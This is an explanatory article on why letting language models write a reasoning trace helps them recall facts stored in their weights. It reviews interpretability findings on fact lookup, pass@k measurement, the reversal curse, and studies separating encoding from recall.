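# Why writing intermediate text helps language models recall facts they fail to give directly

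## How a language model answers a factual question

A large language model stores factual information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can answer many questions from that information alone. Researchers call it parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from what the model reads in its prompt or finds by search. Models often fail to recall this knowledge when they must answer a simple factual question at once, but answer correctly when they first write some text, even though the question requires no reasoning.

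In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the 10th King of Nepal. When it answered directly, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With its reasoning mode on, it wrote some text first and then correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The model had the same weights both times and no search tool, so the correct name must have come from its weights.

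Writing out partial results helps with long multiplication because each one makes the next step easier, but a king's name can't be worked out in steps. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), Google Research's summary of the study, describes the intuition that a model either has such a fact stored or doesn't. If so, extra text should not help. In the Nepal case, the text happened to list the earlier kings, which seem to have acted as cues, but it is unclear why a model that already stores the answer would need them.

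### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare name usually takes several. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding two things to it:

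$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which gathers information only from the vectors at position $i$ and earlier positions. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

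After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Two settings affect the sampling. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and lowering it sharpens them. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a combined threshold such as 0.95.

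A model has a fixed number of layers, so a pass over a hard question is no deeper than a pass over an easy one. When the model answers directly, it has to produce the first token of the king's name in a single pass over the question, and a wrong first token largely determines the rest of the name. If the model writes other text first, each token of that text adds a position with its own vector at every layer, and the answer's position can attend to all of them. The model can then use both the extra computation and the content of the text. Much of the research on the effect consists of attempts to separate these two benefits.

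### Looking up a fact inside the network

The usual account of how language models look up facts goes back to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The study tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. A prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). The researchers disrupted parts of the models' computation to see what got worse.

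The model first accumulates information about the subject in the vector at the subject's last token, over the early and middle layers. When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" back into vocabulary, they got tokens like Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. This enrichment depends mostly on the early MLPs. Cancelling them cut the share of subject-related tokens in the vector by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final position. Then, in the upper layers, attention at the final position extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%.

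The extraction step selects among the attributes in the subject vector. When attention ranked the right attribute first, that attribute had ranked around 1,000th on average among the tokens the subject vector pointed to. So the subject vector can contain a fact that is still far from being the model's output.

Recent studies support this outline but complicate its details. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still call it the canonical picture, but add that several mechanisms at different positions sum their contributions. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested it on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with 2,000 prompts per model. They froze the subject's vector at successive layers and looked for the earliest point at which the model still answered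 correctly. On average that was around layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen, which fits the older account. But retrieving the fact took several layers, often with gaps between them, and no single layer held it. In about 80% of cases they also found a second, deeper set of layers that could retrieve the fact. It is unclear whether models ever use this second set in ordinary operation, because the experiment shows only that an intervention can force them to.

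Models also differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and found that in the Qwen-based ones, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on which continent a country lies in and edited the internal signal that marks which country the question is about. In a Qwen model, this signal steered the formation of the answer across a stretch of layers, but the study found no sustained stretch of that kind in Llama. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) challenges even the idea that MLPs store facts. It trained small transformers on synthetic facts and found the facts in the vectors for the subjects, while the MLP only selected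 the one needed to answer the question.

Looking up the king of Nepal happens in stages, and any of them can fail. Enrichment may not bring up the right attribute, or extraction may select a competing answer. In models that take images, the early stage can go unused. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of how these models retrieve facts, found two active sites in every text-only model it tested, one in the early layers at the subject's tokens and one in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. In the LLaVA family, which adds image input to an existing language model, it found only the late site active when a picture replaced the subject's written name.

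Geva, Hochman and Choe and their colleagues all restricted their samples to prompts that the model already completes correctly, so their results describe successful lookup. They suggest where a direct answer could go wrong, but they do not show what happens inside a model when it gives a wrong answer such as Jitari Malla.

### Single-hop questions and the reasoning switch

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its weights, without documents or search. The question is single-hop if one stored fact answers it and multi-hop if the model has to combine several. Ravfogel and colleagues give the multi-hop example "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", where the model must identify the wife before it can look up her mother.

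A credible theory explains why writing helps with multi-hop questions, such as who someone's wife's mother is. In the idealised setting of Ravfogel and colleagues, a transformer that answers a chain of $k$ relations in one go needs either very wide MLPs or vectors whose size grows exponentially with $k$. If it can write down each intermediate answer, a single layer with vectors of modest size is enough. But a single layer is also enough for one relation without any writing, so the theory doesn't explain why writing helps with single-hop questions.

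The choice of test questions therefore matters. Gekhman and colleagues used two closed-book sets of 1,000 questions each. The first, SimpleQA-Verified, is a cleaned-up collection of realistic questions, 903 of which are labeled single-hop. The second came from EntityQuestions, which fills names into fixed templates. The templates ask who wrote a given book, who is married to a given person, which company makes a given product, or which label represents a given musician, and none of these questions can be broken into simpler ones.

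The text a model writes before its final answer is its trace, also called chain of thought. The effect of a trace is best tested on a model with a reasoning switch, because two different models may know different things. The same weights are used in both modes, but the model is supposed to answer without a trace when reasoning is off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers added this switch by taking a model that already reasoned and training it further on a mix of examples, some with traces and some with an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns reasoning off by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, which the model then continues. Such switches are still common. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) found an official thinking mode in 13 of the 21 open models it compared, all of which handle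 images, video or audio.

Comparing a model's answers with reasoning on and off is a good but imperfect test, because a model can still reason in its visible reply when reasoning is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave mathematics and science questions to three Qwen3 models with reasoning off, and a second model acting as judge found reasoning in the visible reply in 92 to 100% of the cases it examined. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) presents evidence that further training with reasoning off works partly by letting through behaviour from the reasoning mode. Short factual questions give a model less occasion to reason in its reply than competition mathematics does. Where leakage does occur, it should improve the results with reasoning off, making the measured benefit of a reasoning trace too small.

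A second problem can bias the comparison in either direction. Turning thinking on or off changes the prompt as well as the presence of a trace, and the model may have been trained better for one prompt than for the other. *S1Arena-MM* reports results for some models that receive an extra instruction or flag when thinking is on. Given that prompt but no room to write any thought, they scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video than with thinking off, though only a few tokens of formatting had changed. Using identical weights therefore controls for what a model has stored, but researchers still need other controls before they can attribute a difference in scores to the trace.

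### Counting correct answers over many tries

Because models sample their answers, the same question can get a wrong reply on one try and a right one on the next. Accuracy on a single try doesn't show how a model's correct answers are spread across questions. For example, two models could each score 10%, where the first always answers the same tenth of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, while the second has a 10% chance on every question. With ten tries per question, the first model still gets 10% of the questions, while the second gets at least one correct answer on about 65% of them.

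The measure that separates them is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. One could estimate it by drawing exactly $k$ answers per question, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number $n$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

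for each question before averaging over questions. The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$. The numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong ones. The fraction is thus the chance that a random batch of $k$ misses every correct answer.

If a model gives 2 correct answers in 100 to a question, the fraction for $k=10$ simplifies to $(90 \times 89)/(100 \times 99)$, or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. Pass@1 is 0.02, and pass@50 is 0.75. Chen and colleagues showed that the formula above is correct on average, whereas plugging the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives 0.18 here, produces estimates that are too low on average.

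In the original study, OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The second figure assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the samples. Pass@k at high $k$ therefore measures what a model can reach at all, rather than what a user gets. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made it a popular tool for this purpose in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning beat their untrained versions at $k=1$ but fell behind them at large $k$. The training had made good answers more frequent without making new ones available. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to read such curves. A gain that vanishes at large $k$ means that probability has shifted among answers the model could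 already produce, while newly solved problems at the same large $k$ mean that the model can solve more than it could before.

The same interpretation applies to turning reasoning on or off. If a reasoning trace only made the right king more likely than the other candidates, enough direct tries would also find him, and the two curves would meet. If the curve with reasoning on stays higher as $k$ grows, the trace is helping the model produce answers that it does not produce directly within that many tries.

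An answer can be called unreachable only for a given number of tries, because an answer with a 1% chance per try still fails to turn up in 100 tries about 37% of the time. Guessing can also inflate scores, since a model that picked at random among seven continents would have a pass@10 of about 0.79. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing templates with many possible answers, such as names of authors and spouses.

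Sampling settings also matter, because more varied answers help at high $k$. For Qwen3-32B, the team followed the developer's recommendations, which set top-p to 0.95 with reasoning on and 0.8 with it off. The 0.8 cutoff removes roughly the least likely fifth of the probability at each step, and if the first token of the right name falls in that part, no number of direct tries will produce it. The slightly higher temperature with reasoning off increases variety, but the sampler could still account for some of any gap between Qwen's two modes at high $k$. The Gemini 2.5 Flash comparison avoids this problem because the team used the same settings in both modes.

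## Stored facts that a direct question does not retrieve

When a model gets a factual question wrong on every direct try, its weights may lack the fact, or they may contain it in a form that the question does not retrieve. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence that the fact is stored. The cleanest way to get that evidence is to train a model on made-up facts.

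Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as the person's birth date, university and employer. The researchers then taught the models the question format by training them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but failed almost all of the questions. Making the models larger or training them longer did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when each person's biography appeared in several wordings or with its sentences shuffled.

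To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the details from the models' internal vectors. In models trained on varied biographies of each person, the vectors at the person's name contained nearly all of the details, while in models trained on only one biography per person, the information was spread across the other words of the text. The models trained on one biography had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sentences before it, and a question contains the name but not those sentences. The lookup that Geva and colleagues described starts by adding information about the subject to the vector at the subject's name, so attention cannot extract the employer if the name alone does not bring it up.

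Models trained on the web should not fail this completely, because the web describes famous people in many different wordings. When some of the invented people had several biographies, answers also improved for the people who had only one.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to recall a fact when the question reverses the order in which the fact was stated in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the correct description from the name half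 the time, but never the correct name from the description. It assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset.

A model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A", a failure researchers called the reversal curse. A model that reads "A is B" in its prompt can easily reverse it, so the problem is not one of logic.

They also found signs of this with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given a parent it had correctly identified, it could name the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked who her son is. This test is less conclusive, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

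The usual explanation is that models learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), the sentence "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A. It does not directly train the model to predict A from a context that contains B, which the reverse question requires. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a companion to Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, found that models scored virtually 0% when they had to identify a person from an attribute, even when they had stored the facts perfectly.

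Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, so even a very large training set doesn't state all of them in both orders. They greatly improved results on reversal tasks by training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

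### Separating storage from recall

Researchers cannot choose a commercial model's training data and usually cannot see it, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour which facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) does this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It introduces WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts that an automated pipeline extracted from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Developers are likely to train on Wikipedia, and the article shows the kind of context in which the fact would have appeared in the training data.

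Each fact connects a subject with an object that appears later in the text. The study's running example is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Ten questions go with each fact:

- Two encoding prompts give the article's text up to the object. In one, the model has to continue a passage that ends "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". In the other, a question about the venue replaces the unfinished sentence.
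- Four closed-book questions come without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are reverse and ask for the subject ("Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?").
- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the closed-book ones with four options each.

The team sampled eight answers to each question and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed on 98.2% of a sample. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

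$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Answers that the grader could not clearly mark as right or wrong do not count. Writing $E_f$ for the two encoding prompts of a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for its four closed-book questions, the study uses these definitions:

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A model counts as encoding a fact if it produces the fact in most samples for at least one of the two passages. It counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four closed-book questions correctly in most samples. The encoding prompts always run with reasoning off, because a reasoning trace might let the model work out a fact it had not stored. The closed-book questions run both with and without reasoning. Models without a built-in reasoning mode are prompted to write a chain of thought instead.

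Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table describes each one for the Oasis fact and gives its share of all facts for three of the models.

| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Cannot name the club after the passage, and does not know the fact in either mode | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Names the club after the passage, but does not know the fact in either mode | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
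| Recall with thinking | Names the club after the passage, but knows the fact only with reasoning on | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Names the club after the passage, and knows the fact with reasoning off | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot name the club after the passage, but knows the fact with reasoning on | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The last profile covers lucky or well-informed guesses. A model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, where new bands often played at the Boardwalk, a well-known club. The profile may also include facts the model had stored but neither encoding prompt brought out.

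### High encoding, lower recall

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. With reasoning off, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but its detailed results support the higher figures.) For 11% and 12% of the facts, reasoning did not help either. By the study's definitions, most of the facts these models get wrong are ones they have stored.

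Larger models mainly improve on smaller ones by encoding more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model had encoded more facts that it could fail to recall.

The definitions create some of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it succeeds in all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would appear to encode 99% of facts but know only 66%, though it was equally good at both tasks. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about Oasis will probably pass the next, but the example shows that the headline figures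 exaggerate the difference.

The direct questions alone, which ask for the same answer as the encoding prompts, are more informative. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the other 17%, it could produce the answer after a passage from Wikipedia but failed at least one of the direct questions. That is about half the headline gap, but still a large share for single-hop questions.

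The 50% threshold matters less. The strongest models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts when the team required 99% of the gradable answers to be correct.

### Rare facts

Language models do badly on rare facts, often because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Earlier studies generally concluded that the models had no room for these facts or had seen them too seldom to learn them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was substantially larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. In the other three, all small Gemma models,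 a lack of storage still explains much of the problem.

Rarity affects encoding too. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, an elevenfold difference. But it still encoded far more of the rare facts than it could directly recall, so most of its errors on them were failures of recall.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment suggests a reason. A rare fact probably appears in only a few wordings, so a model may learn to produce it only in contexts like the original. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training data.

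Half of the study's closed-book questions borrow the article's phrasing and half are conversational. In 104 statistical comparisons, success rates did not differ significantly between the two. This result does not fit well with the study's broader claim that recall gets worse as a question departs from the wording, context and order of the training text. Removing the passage and reversing the question both reduced recall, but rewording the question had no significant effect. However, the comparisons looked at overall success rates, so they could have missed changes that made some facts harder to recall and others easier.

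### Recognising an answer without producing it

Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, and both direct questions for 82.9%. Reverse questions were also harder when the team repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not. The repeat avoids a possible bias in the first analysis, where the encoding prompts ask for the same answer as the direct questions and so favour facts that a model can state in that direction.

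The reverse questions were no longer harder when models could pick from four options. Nine models did better on them than on the direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google Research's summary of the work, Calderon and Yona (2026) call this recognition, as opposed to recall, and conclude that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". On this view, the model has stored the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in both directions but cannot produce the band's name when given the club's.

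A simpler explanation for the multiple-choice results is that the options put the word "Oasis" in the prompt. A model can then recall where Oasis first played and check whether it matches the club in the question, which requires only the forward fact. Recognition therefore shows that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored a link from the club to the band. The encoding prompts cannot show this either, because they test only the forward direction.

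*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models learn a fact and its reverse as one link that works both ways. The paper studies training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words and making the model fill them in. When training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, reverse accuracy dropped to 0% on all three datasets where this test was possible. Even in the models that succeeded at reversal, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and simple classifiers detected nothing distinctive about the step from one to the other. The models seemed to have learned two separate entries. However, the models were small, and the classifiers could have missed a more complicated connection between the entries.

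Both studies are compatible with the weaker claim that the forward fact is in the weights but a reverse question often fails to retrieve it. Writing may then help because once a trace mentions Oasis as a candidate, the model can use the forward fact to check it, much as it can in multiple choice. This would fit GPT-5's results, where turning reasoning on cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

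### Which facts reasoning recovers

Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. In GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues also took all the facts a model did not know with reasoning off and counted how many it knew with reasoning on. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of these facts when they had encoded them. For facts the models had not encoded, they report 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another, and their detailed results imply about 4–19%. The figures for unencoded facts rest on very few cases. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 such facts and recovered about six of them with reasoning on.

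Models that were only prompted to think step by step gained less. The detailed results imply that Gemma 3 27B recovered about a fifth of the facts it had encoded but did not directly know, and GPT-4.1 about a third.

The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored. They had ruled out more varied answers as the main cause of the improvement in the models trained to reason, and single-hop questions should not require a chain of deductions. But they acknowledge that some of the same pattern would appear if the model were inferring answers instead. A model that has not stored a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it.

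### Whether the encoding test allows guessing

All of these results depend on the encoding test, which gives the model at least 30 words from the article before it answers. A passage about a rock band from Manchester, for example, narrows down the possible venues. If a model can guess the answer from the passage, the test will count a fact as encoded when it is not. Guessing would also distort the comparison between encoded and unencoded facts, because answers that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to guess in a trace.

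To prevent this, the model that selected the facts was instructed to reject any whose answer was obvious from the text. The study reports no direct measurement of how often a model could guess a fact it had never seen, but the smallest model's results provide a partial check. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, so the passages alone do not reveal most of the answers. A larger model could guess more often because it has more background information.

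*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller cue for the same problem, giving 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. For English questions with answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The cue may help the model recall the answer, or it may only help it guess, as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

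To distinguish stored knowledge from guessing, the researchers paired questions that had the same type of answer. For each question, they had the model continue from the first token of the correct answer and, separately, from the first token of the partner question's answer. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. A model that was guessing should continue from either token with equal confidence. In the four models tested, the continuation was more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

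This modest preference is evidence of stored knowledge, but many of the corrected answers may still be guesses, because the models dropped their original answers about as often for the wrong token as for the right one. Letting the models reason without any cue gives stronger evidence. At least one of 16 reasoning samples was right for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected in Llama 3.1 8B and 62% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 59% and 47% of all errors.

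In the same experiment, giving Llama 3.1 8B only the first token of the correct answer fixed more errors than all longer cues combined, which suggests that these answers go wrong mostly at the start. But the model could not easily find the right start by itself. When the researchers had it try 36 possible first characters and score the results, it usually still gave higher confidence to its own wrong start than to the correct one.

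### How far the figures generalise

Facts from Wikipedia are among the easiest for a model to encode. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile appear in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia is one of the most widely copied texts on the web. A detail that appears once in a specialist report is much less likely to be in a model's weights, so the 95–98% figure does not apply to obscure or technical information. For such information, missing knowledge could still be the main problem.

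Developers have also replaced the strongest models in the study with newer ones, which may recall more of what they encode. But newer models did not always do better in the study. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts and directly recalled 57%, both lower than the figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.

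## How much recall improves when the model writes first

The recovery rates on WikiProfile come from eight answers per question, which is enough to tell whether a model usually gets a fact right, but not whether it could ever produce the fact without a reasoning trace. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, both with and without a trace, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on their 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers and plotted pass@k for every k from 1 to 100.

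Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gain on a single try was moderate. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. These comparisons are approximate because the figures with reasoning leave out a few dozen questions. The gap often grew with more tries. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k.

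### What a gap at 100 tries means

If a trace raises the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10%, it doubles the single-try score but makes almost no difference over 100 tries, because direct answering already has a 99% chance of being right at least once. If a trace instead raises the chance from 0.2% to 5%, 100 direct tries will find the answer only 18% of the time, while 100 tries with a trace will almost always find it. A gap at k = 100 therefore comes almost entirely from questions that the model gets right on fewer than about 3% of direct tries.

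This is why Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model reach answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. The curves might still meet after thousands of tries, but someone who asks once for a direct answer will hardly ever get the right one. The result differs from that of Yue and colleagues, whose trained models lost their lead at large k.

One alternative explanation is that traces make a model's guesses more varied. Each sample comes with a different trace, which may lead to a different answer, and 100 varied guesses will include the right answer more often than 100 similar ones. This explanation is somewhat plausible for SimpleQA-Verified. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models, reports in its guide *SimpleQA Verified* that 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers. If a question asks for a year, a few dozen guesses may cover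 all the plausible years.

But varied guessing can't explain the whole effect. Scores on a single try also rose, which varied guessing would not normally cause. Reasoning also helped on EntityQuestions, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

### Omega, a single number for the whole curve

To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues condense each pair of curves into one number, which they call Ω (omega). For each k, they take the difference between pass@k with reasoning on and off, and divide it by the value with reasoning off. They then average these relative improvements, giving each one a weight equal to its k. If $R_k$ is pass@k with reasoning on and $D_k$ is pass@k with direct answering, the formula is:

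$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k \, (R_k - D_k)/D_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}$$

With N = 100, values of k above 50 get three quarters of the total weight, and values from 1 to 10 get about 1%. Ω therefore mostly measures how many more questions the model can answer at least once in 50 to 100 tries, as the researchers intended, and has little to do with the accuracy a user sees.

Ω was higher for the models that did worse on a single try, and highest for Qwen3-32B. It was also higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions, whose facts the models recalled more easily without writing a trace. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more knowledge that they fail to express directly, so they can recover more by writing a trace.

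That may be true, but the pattern also comes partly from measuring gains in relative terms. A rise from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement, while a rise from 60% to 70% is only 17%. In the results reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the choice of measure changes which model gains more. On SimpleQA-Verified, the smaller model, Flash, scored 23.1% with reasoning off and 34.1% at the highest reasoning setting, while the larger model, Pro, went from 45.0% to 57.9%. Flash gained more in relative terms (48% against 29%), but Pro gained more in percentage points (12.9 against 11.0).

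Gekhman and colleagues also ranked only three models. Qwen3-32B had the highest Ω, but it was also the only one with more restrictive sampling settings when reasoning was off, which could have widened its gap at high k.

### Forcing an empty trace

Models without an official way to turn off reasoning show a similar effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) made three open reasoning models answer directly by forcing them to produce an empty thinking block. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Natural Questions (real Google searches), and used MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, for contrast. On the factual questions, a second model extracted the tested model's single final answer, so listing many guesses would not earn credit.

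| Model | Trace | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Empty | 45.2% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| | Normal | 60.1% | 30.7% | 80.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Empty | 41.4% | 23.1% | 71.6% |
| | Normal | 55.1% | 28.0% | 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Empty | 11.8% | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| | Normal | 12.7% | 7.4% | 64.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gained 15 points on TriviaQA with traces that averaged only 94 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The traces averaged 41 tokens on questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than a point on either set of factual questions.

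With an empty trace, GPT-OSS-20B lost most of its ability to solve the competition problems in MATH, so the empty block did stop it from working things out. The 1.5B model scored as well on MATH with an empty trace as with a normal one. It is unlikely to have solved 65% of the problems without writing anything down, so it probably did its working in the visible reply. If it also wrote some text there before answering the trivia questions, the comparison would understate the benefit of writing first. But it recalled so little with either trace that it probably had few of the facts stored.

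The 15-point gain could also be an overestimate of what the trace itself contributes. These models learned to write a trace before they answer, so an empty one is unfamiliar and may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to recall.

Ma and Hewitt also tried adding the words "think step-by-step" to the prompt of models that were already reasoning. This raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models and two datasets. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The three open models got slightly worse on MATH. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models do not do their best reasoning about facts by default, and suggest that this is because their reasoning training focused on subjects like mathematics. GPT-5.2, the fourth model, fits this explanation less well, because the added words improved its recall by 0.7 and 1.1 points but its mathematics by 1.2.

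### Why earlier studies found little benefit

Before models had built-in reasoning modes, researchers usually concluded that a chain of thought did little for factual questions. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting improved results by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

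These results conflict with the newer ones less than they seem to. Most of the datasets Sprague and colleagues used were multiple-choice or gave the model a text to work from, and neither format tests recall very directly. Many models that can't produce a fact can still recognise it among four options, as the WikiProfile results showed. The models Sprague and colleagues tested had learned to write out their steps on reasoning problems, but most came before the reinforcement learning that trains newer models to write a long trace before answering.

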